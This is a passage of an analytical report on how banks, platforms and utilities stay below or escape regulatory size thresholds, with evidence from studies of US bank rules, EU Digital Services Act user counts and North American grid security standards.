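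Few banks stay below the $10 billion threshold for good. Ballew and colleagues counted 93 banks that had reached at least $8 billion in assets before 2015, and only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. Banks grew more slowly as they approached the threshold, mainly by taking in fewer new deposits. They then grew faster as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks. A bank that has to pay to comply with the rules would rather spread the cost over $13 billion of assets than $10.1 billion.

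The model explains why banks usually wait only briefly below the threshold. Average asset growth in Alvero and colleagues' sample was 7.7% a year. At that rate, a bank's preferred size rises from $10 billion to $11 billion in about fifteen months, and after that the bank does better to cross the threshold.

While waiting to cross the $10 billion threshold, the banks in the study by Ballew and colleagues mostly cut back on buying securities, and the researchers found no sign that they lent less to small businesses. More worryingly, they crossed it by buying banks that were larger and riskier than the targets of comparable acquisitions. A rule meant to increase oversight of banks above the threshold thus encouraged some banks to grow suddenly by taking on another bank's problems. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself over time, the effects were about the same size but no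 longer statistically significant.

### When regulators moved the thresholds

A stronger test of whether the rules cause the clustering is to see if the cluster moves when the threshold does. In 2019, US regulators replaced the single $50 billion threshold for large-bank rules with steps at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, which took effect in 2020. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (Siedlarek and Wang, 2026), a study for the Cleveland Fed, compared bank sizes before and after the change, from 2016 to 2023.

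Before 2020, about three quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards this cluster weakened, and banks crossed $50 billion about twice as often. Banks between $80 billion and $120 billion had been spread fairly evenly, but under the new rules the number at around $90 billion rose sharply. A weaker cluster also appeared below $250 billion. Only six banks came near $700 billion, too few to test for a cluster there.

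The difference between the two new clusters fits what the rules require. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces supervisors' stress tests and a set of liquidity requirements for the first time. At $250 billion, its existing duties mostly become stricter or more frequent. The cost probably rises more at $100 billion, where there is also more avoidance.

The number of banks involved is small. A single bank that stays at $90 billion from 2020 to 2023 adds sixteen quarterly observations to the cluster, so a few cautious banks could produce most of it. The new thresholds also did not stop banks from growing past them. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two before. These counts are hard to compare because pandemic deposits and inflation also pushed up bank assets in those years. Still, the pandemic does not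 obviously explain why the cluster faded where the rules were removed and appeared where they were introduced.

### Thresholds that rise with the economy

Most US bank thresholds are fixed in dollars, so, as Labonte and Perkins point out, inflation lowers them in real terms every year. A bank can cross one just because prices have gone up.

Banks want regulators to update the thresholds. The February *Letter to Prudential Regulators on Indexing* (2026) urged the three federal bank regulators to adopt a formal system for adjusting the large-bank thresholds. According to ABA Banking Journal (2026), trade associations asked the Federal Reserve to raise the thresholds for growth and inflation since 2019, index them automatically after that, and reconsider the number of categories. Michelle Bowman said on 4 June that the Fed was working to keep its thresholds properly calibrated. *Fed tailoring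 review could ease requirements for six banks*, a Risk Quantum analysis, found that updating the thresholds for economic growth could lower requirements for six large banks, with American Express and Deutsche Bank's US business among the main beneficiaries.

Other proposals go much further than correcting for inflation. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, proposed raising the threshold for its "heightened standards" on risk management from $50 billion to $700 billion. PolicyRisk (2025) reports that this would cut the number of covered institutions from 38 to 8. The argument about growth also applies to the G-SIB surcharge. The Financial Services Forum calculates that the Fed's March 2026 proposal would lower the average US surcharge from 2.7% to 2.3%, and that a full adjustment for growth since 2012 would lower it to 1.7%.

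Indexing the threshold would stop inflation from pushing banks over it when they have not grown in real terms. Costs would still jump at the threshold, so banks would still have a reason to stay below it, and they could do so for longer. If the $10 billion threshold rose by 4% a year, a bank with average growth would take more than two and a half years, instead of fifteen months, to reach the size at which crossing is worthwhile. Smaller steps in regulation, like those of 2019, give banks less reason to wait below each threshold but create more thresholds at which they might wait.

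### A threshold that hurt the people it was meant to help

Avoidance can also harm the people a rule exists to protect. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 encourages US banks to lend in the communities where they operate, including poorer ones. A 1995 reform classified banks as small or large, with the threshold at $250 million of assets. Examiners visited large banks every two years instead of every five, and tested their investments and branches as well as their lending. A bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million on 31 December of either of the previous two years, so it could exceed the threshold one December and still avoid the stricter tests.

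Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra (2022), in *Strategically Staying Small*, found a cluster of banks below $250 million in assets between 1996 and 2004. They found no cluster there between 1986 and 1993, and none at $150 million or $350 million. Banks with between $200 million and $250 million in 1994 grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly after the reform than other banks below $350 million. The slowdown began in 1995, and much of it came from making fewer property and business loans.

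These banks also turned down more applicants from poorer areas. Their rejection rate for the loans the Act is meant to encourage rose by 1.3 to 2.2 percentage points compared with their other loans, after allowing for local economic conditions. Other banks serving the same neighbourhoods did not lend more to make up for it. In counties with many branches of such banks, the share of small businesses fell by an extra amount equal to about eight months of its normal decline, and individual inventors received about 4% fewer patents. The effects on small businesses and patents are less directly linked to the rule, so other local changes could more easily explain them.

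According to Cespedes and colleagues, the Act as a whole increased lending in underserved areas, so avoidance cancelled part of the benefit. A regulator that studied only the banks above $250 million would have missed the harm, because it came from banks that never faced the stricter tests.

Cespedes and colleagues could not determine whether banks were avoiding a continuing cost or the one-off cost of building the necessary systems. Banks that stayed small made more profit on their loans, which suggests a continuing cost. But banks did not cluster at a new $1 billion threshold in 2005, where the banks near it had already paid to meet the large-bank tests, which suggests a one-off cost. If most of the cost is one-off, a regulator could reduce avoidance by giving firms more time, or help, to prepare.

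### When escape is what the regulator wanted

Policymakers intend some of this avoidance. If a bank is dangerous because it is large, a rule that leads it to shrink has worked, even if the bank shrank only to escape the rule. Morgan and Yang ask whether the cluster of banks below $10 billion is a fault or a feature, and quote Jeremy Stein, a former Federal Reserve governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax. Such requirements discourage growth, but a firm that gains a lot from being large can still meet them and grow, which a fixed cap on size would not allow.

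When a firm shrinks below a threshold, the danger it poses to the financial system may not have fallen along with the measure used to designate it. One way to tell is to compare the harm its failure would do on an ordinary day before and after the change, including any danger from firms that took over business it gave up. A cut that lasts a week fails this test, as does the sale of a risky business to a buyer that runs it in the same way.

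Staying just below the $10 billion threshold does not make the financial system noticeably safer, because regulators do not regard a $10 billion bank as systemically important. It mainly lets the bank avoid consumer supervision, the cap on card fees and the Volcker Rule, so the bank's customers go without the extra supervision.

At $100 billion the answer is less clear. A bank that stays at $90 billion would do less damage if it failed than the larger bank it might have become. But it avoids the supervisors' stress tests, so a weakness may go unnoticed for longer. Whether the public is safer depends on how much size matters compared with supervision, and the clusters don't measure that.

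Avoidance may also work against the aim of limiting the largest banks. In simulations by Alvero and colleagues, banks above $50 billion had a larger market share with the Dodd-Frank costs than without them, although they faced the strictest rules. Medium-sized banks held back their growth, and fewer small banks entered the market. A regulator therefore cannot infer from a cluster of smaller banks that business has moved away from the largest ones. The simulations do not show that the system became more dangerous, because they leave out any change in how much risk the big banks take.

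### Global banks near a bucket line

The G-SIB surcharge is the clearest case of a rule meant to make firms less dangerous by giving them a reason to shrink. Migueis and Peirce (2025) looked for signs of this in *Effect of the GSIB surcharge on the systemic risk*. They reasoned that banks with scores close to the next bucket have the most to gain from restraint, so the activities that count towards their scores should grow more slowly over the following year.

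The sample began with 93 banks between 2013 and 2021 and excluded any observation with a starting score below 100, because no bank with such a score reached the 130-point threshold a year later. That left 276 bank-years from 40 banks. A bank counted as close to an increase if its score was within about 5% of the next bucket, which means 219 points or more for banks in the lowest bucket.

The results are weak. When the test compared each bank only with its own record, the securities that banks near an increase held for trading or sale grew 18.7 percentage points more slowly. That effect mostly disappeared when the test also used differences between banks. In this second version, lending to other financial firms and underwriting each grew 7.7 points more slowly, but neither result was significant in the first version. Growth in the total score did not slow significantly in either version.

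Of the main analysis's 48 estimates of the effect of being near the top or bottom of a bucket, six are statistically significant at the 10 percent level, and chance alone would produce about five. The most consistent result among the six is that total exposures grew 3.5 to 3.9 percentage points faster at banks that had just entered a bucket. Migueis and Peirce suggest that banks cross a threshold when they plan to keep growing, much as US banks do at $10 billion.

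Migueis and Peirce also tested whether being near a bucket line affected a bank's SRISK, an estimate of how much capital it would lack in a future financial crisis, and found no detectable effect. SRISK is not used to calculate the surcharge. A bank can lower its G-SIB score by rearranging a few items, but it would find SRISK harder to lower without becoming safer or smaller.

Results for the US version of the surcharge were similar, but they come from only eight banks and at most 40 observations per test. Banks close to a surcharge increase somewhat limited their holdings of securities for trading or sale, but the amount of securities they had issued grew faster.

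The surcharge could still affect banks' size despite these findings. Only 36 of the 276 observations were of banks close to a surcharge increase, so the study could easily miss a moderate effect. It also compares one year-end with the next, so it would not detect cuts that a bank makes to its derivatives every December. This may be why it found no effect on derivatives, while Naylor and colleagues found a large one within the year. The study also tests only whether banks near a threshold behave differently from other large banks, so it would not show whether the surcharge makes all G-SIBs a little more cautious.

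Other studies that Migueis and Peirce review found slower growth. Violon and colleagues (2020) found that banks expanded their balance sheets less after joining the G-SIB list. Goel and colleagues (2022) found that higher surcharges made less profitable banks contract, while profitable ones continued to become more systemically important. The model of a firm's choice would predict this, since the banks with the most to gain from growth accept the surcharge. Those banks may be the ones regulators most want to restrain.

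### Four non-banks that left the list

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) designated four non-bank firms after the crisis: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital, General Electric's financial arm. All four have since lost the designation, for different reasons.

The Council designated GE Capital in July 2013, partly because it relied on short-term borrowing from other financial firms and had a leading position in several funding markets, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US Financial Stability Oversight Council Votes to Rescind Designation of GE Capital* (2016). A firm that relies on such borrowing can fail quickly if lenders stop renewing their loans. GE Capital then sold more than $150 billion of assets, as ThinkAdvisor's *FSOC votes to rescind GE Capital's SIFI designation* (2016) reports. The official statement, which DS News quotes, says it also changed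 its funding model and reorganised.

FSOC's *Basis for the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Rescission of Its Determination* (2016) is dated 28 June 2016. The next day, the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016) announced that the vote to rescind was unanimous. According to American Banker, Jacob Lew, then Treasury Secretary, told reporters that the decision showed that designation was a "two-way process".

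GE Capital is the best example of a firm that escaped designation by lowering its risk. It gave up the funding that had worried the Council, and the change was too large and lasting to be a measurement artifact. The assets it sold still exist, though, so the gain to the whole system depends on how their new owners fund them. It is also hard to say how much of the change designation caused, because General Electric was mainly an industrial company and may have wanted to leave finance anyway. American Banker reported that when GE Capital applied for release, its chief executive, Keith Sherin, said in a press statement that its plan to shrink and reduce its risk had succeeded, but a company seeking release has an incentive to say so.

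Hughes Hubbard's *A Retooled General Electric* (2016), a law firm note, presented litigation and a fundamental change of business as two ways out for a designated company. MetLife sued, and a federal district court struck down its designation in 2016. The government defended the designation for a time, but MetLife permanently lost the label in January 2018. The judgment changed what the Council had to show, without making MetLife's failure any less dangerous. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the court's opinion is consistent with both the cost-benefit test and assessing how likely a firm is to get into trouble.

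AIG lost its label in 2017 and Prudential in October 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Erases 'Too-Big-to-Fail' Label on Prudential* (2018). FSOC's *Notice and Explanation of the Basis* (2018) sets out the case for releasing Prudential, but the Council redacted parts of it. Banking and Finance Law Daily (2018) complained that the redactions hide some of the reasoning about what had changed since 2013. The Council concluded that Prudential's failure would be unlikely to bring down the financial system. It also thought the failure could cause serious problems for Prudential's counterparties in securities lending and derivatives, according to ThinkAdvisor (2018).

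The vote to release Prudential was unanimous, but one member had reservations about the method. Watt (2018), in *Prudential Financial Inc Member Views*, argued that the Council should examine both legal grounds, a firm's financial distress and the nature of its activities, before it designates or releases a firm. He voted for release because he believed Prudential would also qualify under the second ground. Americans for Financial Reform's *Regulators were wrong to remove Prudential Financial* (2018), a statement by an advocacy group, opposed the decision. Part of the Council's reasoning is not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much the risk from Prudential had fallen and how much the Council's view of that risk had changed.

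The Council is not known to have designated another non-bank since. CIGFO suggested in July 2026 that the Council's designations committee, which had not met for years, should be required to meet only when a company is under in-depth review. FSOC's *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), proposed in March, would make designation harder by requiring a threat of severe damage to the broader economy. The 2023 guidance defined a threat to stability as something that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. Under the proposal, the Council would also consider how likely a firm is to fail, so it could decline to designate one whose collapse would be disastrous but seems unlikely.

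Under the proposal, a firm under review could also do what GE Capital did, but before being designated, by following the steps the Council identifies. That could reduce danger without years of supervision, if the steps address the danger and the firm keeps to them. But a firm that avoids designation this way would not come under Federal Reserve supervision, and it is unclear who would notice if the old risks returned.

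In July Treasury staff briefed the Council on the public comments about the proposal, according to the Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting on July 15, 2026* (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience and Regulatory Reform* (2026) reproduces the official account of the Council's next reported meeting, on 29 September, which covers bank supervision, household finances and the Council's budget but does not mention a final version of the proposal.

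## Firms that count themselves: platform users and critical utility assets

Accounting rules leave a bank little choice about how to count a loan, so a bank that wants to stay below $10 billion in assets has to limit its size. Where no such rules exist, a firm can sometimes stay below a threshold without changing its business, by choosing a counting method that gives a lower number. The European Commission designates online platforms in the EU based on user figures that the platforms publish themselves. North American utilities once had even more freedom, because they decided for themselves which of their power plants and substations were critical.

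Regulators have good reasons to ask the firm, since a platform knows more about its visitors than they do, and a utility's engineers know which substation the local grid cannot do without. But the firm also has the most to lose from a high figure. It can produce a low one without lying, by choosing whichever defensible method gives the lowest figure or by never collecting the data that would put it over the threshold.

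### How platforms count their users

The Digital Services Act counts a platform's "average monthly active recipients" in the EU. A person can be one just by seeing content that the platform hosts for others, without buying, posting or clicking on anything. The figure is supposed to be a number of people, so the platform has to clean up its traffic data. Husovec (2024), in *Statement in Intervention by Stichting “ARTICLE 19” in Technius v Commission*, a court filing for a free-expression group, lists repeat visits by the same person, accidental visits, visits by bots and visits from outside the EU as things to discount. Each of these corrections requires an estimate, and someone who uses a phone and a laptop can easily be counted twice.

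Platforms had to publish their first user figures by 17 February 2023. If the Commission or a national authority doubts a figure, it can ask the platform for more information about the calculation. The Commission does not have to accept the answer, and can designate a service based on the published figure, the platform's reply, or any other information it has.

The Act also allows the Commission to set the counting method in a delegated act, a binding regulation that fills in the details of a law. The Commission had not done so when the first challenges reached the courts, so each platform chose its own method. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that two platforms' figures are therefore not necessarily comparable. According to Brandstätter's *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* (2026), the lack of a set method could determine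 whether smaller services, and those that mix several functions, cross the threshold.

### Zalando's 30 million and the Commission's 83 million

Zalando is a German online fashion shop that sells its own stock and lets other retailers sell on its site through a "Partner Programme". Only the programme makes it an online platform, because the Act covers services that host information from others. The relevant user count was therefore the number of people who saw the partners' products.

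More than 83 million people used Zalando's site each month. Zalando attributed about 30 million of them to its partners, based on the value of the partners' sales. The Commission counted all 83 million and designated the site in April 2023.

Zalando sued, and the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, ruled against it on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025), Zalando lost mainly because it could not tell which visitors had seen partners' information, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. When Zalando and a partner sold the same item, the site showed a single product page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size.

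The value of sales was a poor guide, as a short calculation shows. Thirty million is about 36% of 83 million. Suppose that 36% of the product pages on the site carried partners' information and each visitor looked at only two random pages a month. The chance of missing the partners both times would be 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%, so 59% of visitors would have seen at least one partner's product. That is 49 million people, which is above the threshold. With five pages each, the figure would be about 74 million.

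The court accepted that a platform may count only the people who saw others' content, provided it has a reliable way of doing so. A platform that never measured this gets the higher count. Before the ruling, a platform might have benefited from not measuring.

Zalando also argued that the rules were too vague and treated it unfairly. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had counted visitors for Zalando but users for other firms, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported when the company sued. The court held that the Act gives platforms some flexibility but makes them responsible for choosing a reliable method that does not underestimate their user numbers. According to A&L Goodbody, the judges thought that if other platforms counted too few people, the platforms were at fault, not the law.

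Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in November 2025. Amazon also lost a challenge to its designation and appealed, and the Commission filed its own appeal in the same dispute. Both cases were still open in October 2026, according to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a running summary of the law by a professor in London.

### Stripchat and the visitors who left quickly

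Technius, which runs the pornographic streaming site Stripchat, reached a low figure more directly. It took estimates from Similarweb, a firm that measures web traffic, and removed "bounces", which usually means visits that end after a single page. This left 31.8 million monthly users, against about 62 million by the Commission's count, according to Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA*.

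On those figures the adjustment removed about half the audience, although removing 28% would have been enough to escape designation. The adjustment is hard to defend, because somebody who opens one page and leaves has still seen that page. A bounce rate also usually describes visits, not people. If half of all visits are bounces and each visit is independent, a person who visits four times in a month has only a one in sixteen chance of bouncing every time. Cutting the count of people by half would then remove many who stayed at least once.

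Husovec argued that the Commission had accepted Technius's underlying data and rejected only a discount that had no basis in the Act. He conceded that the Commission should make the counting rules more predictable once it had enough evidence, but thought it could hardly have done so in the law's first months.

The General Court dismissed Technius's case on 14 October 2026, more than a year after the Commission ended the designation in May 2025. Technius had continued the case, arguing that new user data showed the site should never have been on the list (Brandstätter, 2025, *Stripchat urges EU court to annul 2023 DSA designation*). The judges agreed that Technius still had an interest in a ruling, according to the headnote reproduced in InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026). Peers lists challenges by Pornhub, XNXX and XVideos as still pending.

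Zalando's user figure was a little over a third of the Commission's, and Stripchat's was about half. These are the cases the Commission noticed, and in both it had a larger total to start from. An undercount is much harder to spot when nobody outside the firm has seen the total.

### Services close to 45 million

If platforms often understated their user numbers, an unusual number should report just under the 45 million threshold. Nobody can test this properly, because some services do not publish an exact number. Pexels, a stock photo site, states only that its monthly average for January to June 2026 was "below 45 million", which could mean 44 million or 4 million.

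The designated services give some evidence that firms do not always report the lowest figure they can. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox based on the user numbers their companies had declared, which were 159.1 million, 57.2 million and 46.6 million respectively. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that only XNXX, listed at exactly 45 million, is closer to the threshold than Roblox. Roblox could have fallen below the threshold by discounting 4% of its users. It may have counted honestly, or it may have expected to grow past the threshold soon, so that a low figure would have delayed designation by only a few months.

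The Commission reviewed the procedure in November 2025, as the Act required. According to its *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), it had by then designated 23 platforms and two search engines, more than it had expected, and ended one designation. It judged the 45-million-user threshold well calibrated and kept it. It has to adjust the figure only if the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, and the population had grown by just 2.7 million. Because the threshold counts users, it does not tighten with inflation as the US bank thresholds do.

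The Commission's best evidence that the procedure works quickly came from the online marketplaces Temu and Shein. Neither offered a service covered by the Act when the EU adopted it in 2022. Temu opened its EU marketplace in April 2023, and the Commission designated it about a year later. By October 2024, Temu reported 93.7 million monthly users. Shein reported 108 million in February 2024, and the Commission designated it within two months.

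These examples show that the procedure can identify a service that is far over the threshold and reports it, but they show little about whether it would identify one that is slightly over and reports being under. The Commission's assessment of the threshold does not test any platform's count, and reviewing the services on a list cannot show how many are missing.

The Commission was more concerned about services that combine several functions, some of which the Act does not cover. It designated WhatsApp in January 2026 based on the 51.7 million users of its Channels feature, which lets people broadcast to followers, and it classed ChatGPT as a search engine because it can search the web. For services like these, deciding which part's users to count may matter more than counting them accurately. The Commission must review the question again by November 2027.

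### Utilities that chose their own critical assets

The first mandatory security standards for the North American grid gave utilities more discretion than a choice of counting method. Each company had to devise a "risk-based assessment", use it to list its facilities that were critical to the grid, and then list the computer systems that ran them. A company that found no critical assets had little more to do.

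The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) surveyed companies on the second half of 2008. Michael Assante, its chief security officer, wrote to the industry about the results on 7 April 2009. In the letter, Assante (2009), in *Critical Cyber Asset Identification*, reported that:

- 31% of separate companies had found at least one critical asset, and 23% had found a critical computer system
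- only 29% of the companies that own or operate power plants had found a critical asset
- fewer than 63% of the owners of transmission lines had found one.

Assante wrote that most smaller companies own nothing that deserves the highest level of protection, so he did not treat the overall figures as proof of evasion. The figures for plant and transmission owners worried him more. In one group, 73% had reported no critical assets, and he said NERC would check whether it was possible that none of those companies owned anything whose loss would affect the grid.

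Assante attributed this mainly to habits of thought. Engineers design the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important single component, so they rarely see any one plant or substation as critical. But an attacker on a computer network can reach many sites at once and can misuse equipment as well as switch it off. Assante thought companies had assumed that nothing was critical and then added assets one by one, and he suggested they instead assume that everything was critical and rule assets out.

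Self-interest would have the same effect as that habit, so the survey cannot separate the two. A company that listed fewer assets had less to protect, and it could sincerely believe that its list was complete. The cause matters less to a regulator than it might seem, because either one can lead a company to leave out an important substation.

NERC also dealt with a practical obstacle to honesty, since a company that admitted in late 2009 to having missed an asset might immediately have been late with the security work. In a December bulletin, NERC (2009) urged companies to reconsider their lists without waiting for the next version of the standards. It would count the compliance deadlines from 1 April 2010 for anything they added before then.

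Uniform criteria eventually replaced the companies' own methods. The ISO/RTO Council (2011), a group of grid operators, supported that change but called the version then under discussion an "interim step". The next version, in force since 2016, introduced the high, medium and low impact ratings.

### Splitting a plant's controls to stay under 1,500 megawatts

A power plant's capacity is much harder to dispute than whether the plant is critical, but the rule for plants does not depend on capacity alone. A control system ranks as medium impact under this criterion if a fault in it or an attack on it could, within 15 minutes, affect units at the same site that total at least 1,500 megawatts. An owner can therefore get below the threshold by dividing the controls into separate systems, without changing the plant itself.

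If a plant has four 500-megawatt units on one control network, that network ranks as medium because it can affect 2,000 megawatts. If the owner splits it into two networks that each run two units, neither can affect more than 1,000 megawatts. Both then rank as low unless another criterion applies, and the owner has fewer security duties.

Dividing the plant's network looks like avoidance, and the owner may well do it to save money. It may also be good security, because an attacker who breaks into one network can now stop only half the plant. The division also lasts all year, unlike a bank's cuts in December.

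Whether the public gains depends on how separate the two networks really are. Suppose that the single network, with stricter protection, has a 1% chance each year of a serious break-in, and that each half, with lighter protection, has a 2% chance. Splitting the network then doubles the expected loss of capacity from 20 to 40 megawatts. But the grid can usually cope with losing 1,000 megawatts, and the greater danger is losing both halves at once. If the halves are fully independent, splitting the network cuts the chance of losing all the capacity at once from 1% to 0.04%.

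The two halves may not be independent, because they may run the same software, depend on the same supplier's remote connection, and share staff and passwords. If an attacker who gets into one half has a better than even chance of getting into the other, the plant is more likely to lose all four units than it was before. Assante's warning about attacks on many sites at once also applies, because the criterion treats each plant on its own. A company could own ten separate 1,000-megawatt blocks with the same weakness and have no medium-impact system under this rule.

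Dividing a plant's controls improves security if the owner also removes those shared connections. Redrawing the network diagram while leaving them in place is mostly avoidance. It is hard to know which is more common, because utilities keep the details of their control systems confidential for security reasons and there appears to be no public count of the plants that have divided their controls.

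### Checking the number

Audits can catch under-reporting only if they include firms that say they fall below the threshold. The Digital Services Act's yearly independent audits cover only platforms the Commission has already designated, so they miss any platform that has wrongly stayed off the list. NERC's approach was better here because Assante promised to review companies that had reported no critical assets, and audits began that July.

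However, a company's judgement of what is critical is far harder to audit than a plant's megawatts, which an auditor can check against records. Sahin, Sahin and colleagues, in *The Challenges and Opportunities with Cybersecurity Regulations*, interviewed 22 professionals who had audited, applied or written the grid standards, and heard complaints that audits were subjective and inconsistent. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own contacts, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

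A regulator can compare a firm's own user count with data from outside the firm. When the Commission set the yearly fees that pay for supervision, it used two measurement firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, to work out how many users each designated service had. Meta and TikTok challenged their fees, and the General Court annulled them on procedural grounds on 10 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2025), a method so essential to the fee belonged in a delegated act, but the Commission had put it in an annex to each decision. The judges left the fees in place temporarily so that the Commission could adopt the method properly.

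Outside data would have settled only some of the disputes over designation. Technius relied on Similarweb data, and the dispute was over what to subtract from the visitor figures. An outside firm can estimate how many people visited Zalando's site, but it would struggle to tell how many of them saw a partner's products.

A rebuttable presumption of coverage puts the burden of proof on the firm. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a separate law on the market power of large technology companies, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three numerical tests. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, is challenging its gatekeeper status in the Court of Justice. On 15 October 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the judges, proposed that a company should have to rebut the presumption with "a high degree of plausibility". Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*,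 notes that this standard is stricter than the one ByteDance wanted, under which raising doubts would be enough, but does not require near-certainty. The court does not have to follow the opinion.

That presumption applies only after the company has supplied the numbers. An annex to the same law, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, makes the company responsible for avoiding both under-counting and over-counting, and requires it to explain its method and the risk of error. The Zalando ruling goes further by applying a presumption to the count itself, much as Assante wanted utilities to start with every asset on the list.

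A presumption wrongly includes some firms. Some of Zalando's 83 million visitors probably never saw a partner's product. This error is tolerable when the firm can correct it by keeping better records, as a marketplace can. It would be much harsher on a small firm that cannot afford to keep such records, although few firms near 45 million users are in that position.

Officials may also be able to override the result. The Commission can override a platform's user count but not the threshold. It cannot put a service with 20 million users in the top class, however dangerous it thinks the service is, or exempt a large service because it seems harmless. Technius argued that Stripchat had no political debate and so posed little systemic risk. Husovec replied that risk matters under the Act only after designation, when a less risky service has less to fix. British regulators, by contrast, could designate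 an essential operator below the threshold for its sector.

An override works only when someone notices the firm. Husovec argued that the Commission has a strong duty to investigate figures that let a company escape designation, because members of the public can do little except ask the EU courts to declare that the Commission has failed to act, and they would need evidence. A statement that a service has fewer than 45 million users doesn't provide that evidence. If every platform had to publish its actual number of users and explain how it counted them, researchers and rivals could at least see which claims were worth checking.

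## Whether designated banks take less risk

A bank can cut its derivatives for a few days in December, or stop growing at $90 billion, without making any of its loans safer. The best evidence on whether designation reduces risk-taking comes from banking, because regulators and data firms keep records of individual loans. Researchers can use these records to see which firms a bank lends to, how risky those firms are, and whether the lending changes after designation.

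Loan records also help account for differences between banks' customers. A designated bank may lend less to a steelmaker because the steelmaker needs less money. But if the steelmaker borrows from two banks and only the designated one cuts its loan, the steelmaker's needs cannot explain the difference. This comparison works only for firms with at least two lenders, which tend to be larger.

### Lending to risky firms

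The FSB published its first list of G-SIBs on 4 November 2011. *GSIB Status and Corporate Lending* (Degryse, Mariathasan and Tang, 2020) compares 28 banks on that list with 53 other large banks, from one year before the list to one year after. It uses data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Designated banks cut their lending to a given firm by about 6% relative to the other banks. The cut was 8.5% for the riskiest third of firms, with no detectable cut for the safest third. The paper measures risk with the O-score, a formula that predicts bankruptcy from nine figures in a firm's accounts.

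Reporting tricks probably do not explain this result. The O-score comes from the borrower's accounts, so the bank cannot improve it by changing its own models. Syndicated loans also usually last for years, so they are poorly suited to shrinking a balance sheet for a few days in December. The loan amounts are less exact because the database gave each bank's share for only 23% of the loans, and the researchers split each of the others equally among its lenders. They also inferred each bank's holdings from the loans' start and due dates, so a bank that sold its share early would still appear to hold it.

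In November 2009 the Financial Times published a leaked preliminary list of 24 banks, 19 of which the FSB later designated. If designation causes the cut in lending, designated banks missing from the leaked list should have reacted more strongly, because their designation was news to investors and managers. These banks cut lending to a given firm by 11.1%, while the banks on the leaked list cut it by 4.9%.

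The banks whose designation was unexpected provide the cleanest test. In their continuing relationships, they cut lending to safe and risky firms alike, but they ended more relationships with risky firms and started fewer. Under a stricter test that allows each firm's demand for credit to change over time, the estimated cut by these banks falls to 4.8%, and there is no detectable cut by the others.

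The timing also makes it hard to isolate the effect of designation. Europe was in a debt crisis, and 17 of the first 29 G-SIBs were European. Nine days before the list came out, the European Banking Authority told 61 banks to raise their capital ratios. Degryse and colleagues allowed for that order and for the US stress tests, but the crisis may have affected the largest European banks in other ways. The G-SIBs had also been expanding their lending faster than the other banks before November 2011, so the two groups were already on different paths.

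Behn and Schramm (2020), in *The impact of G-SIB identification on bank lending*, studied syndicated loans over a longer period, 2010 to 2018. They found no effect on total lending, but the designated banks' borrowers and loans became substantially less risky. The longer period makes the result less dependent on one crisis year, although it also includes more of the other reforms that affected big banks.

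Both studies find that designated banks moved away from risky borrowers, but their findings differ on how much these banks lend. Both findings on the amount of lending could be correct if it fell at first and later recovered.

### Banks near a national threshold

*Impact of higher capital buffers on banks' lending and risk-taking* (Cappelletti, Ponte Marques and Varraso, 2024) found that kind of recovery among smaller banks. It compared euro area banks just above and just below the thresholds for designation as O-SIIs between 2014 and 2017. EU countries choose their O-SIIs by scoring banks on ten indicators. A bank normally qualifies at 350 points, though a country can set the threshold anywhere from 275 to 425.

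The threshold does not decide every designation, because national authorities can use their judgement. In the first round they added 17 banks that had scored below it, 11 of them in Germany, and exempted a few that had scored high enough. Researchers therefore use a "fuzzy" regression discontinuity, which divides the jump in behaviour at the threshold by the jump in the chance of designation. If banks just above the threshold lend 1 percentage point less than banks just below it, and crossing it raises the chance of designation by 80 percentage points, the estimated effect of designation is a reduction of 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25 percentage points.

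Banks that had to raise their capital buffer by about 0.5% of risk-weighted assets in a year at first reduced lending to households by about 0.2 percentage points and to financial firms by about 1.3 points. Lending then recovered. In the medium term, the risk weights on household loans fell, which suggests that these banks had moved to safer borrowers. The buffer increase had no clear effect on lending to companies, possibly because banks wanted to keep the higher interest those loans earned.

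The lending figures are fairly hard to manipulate, but the risk weights are easier. Cappelletti and colleagues attribute the fall in risk weights to changes in lending standards and in how banks assess and manage risk, not to banks taking more collateral. Lending a smaller share of a house's price reduces a bank's risk, but counting existing collateral more generously changes only the calculation. They also mention better economic conditions, but those would have helped banks on both sides of the threshold and so cannot explain a gap between them.

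The medium-term results also span only a short period. Seven countries postponed their first buffers beyond 2016, so the data cover only the start of the regime for their banks. We can learn little from these results about the largest global banks, which are far above the threshold.

### The whole balance sheet

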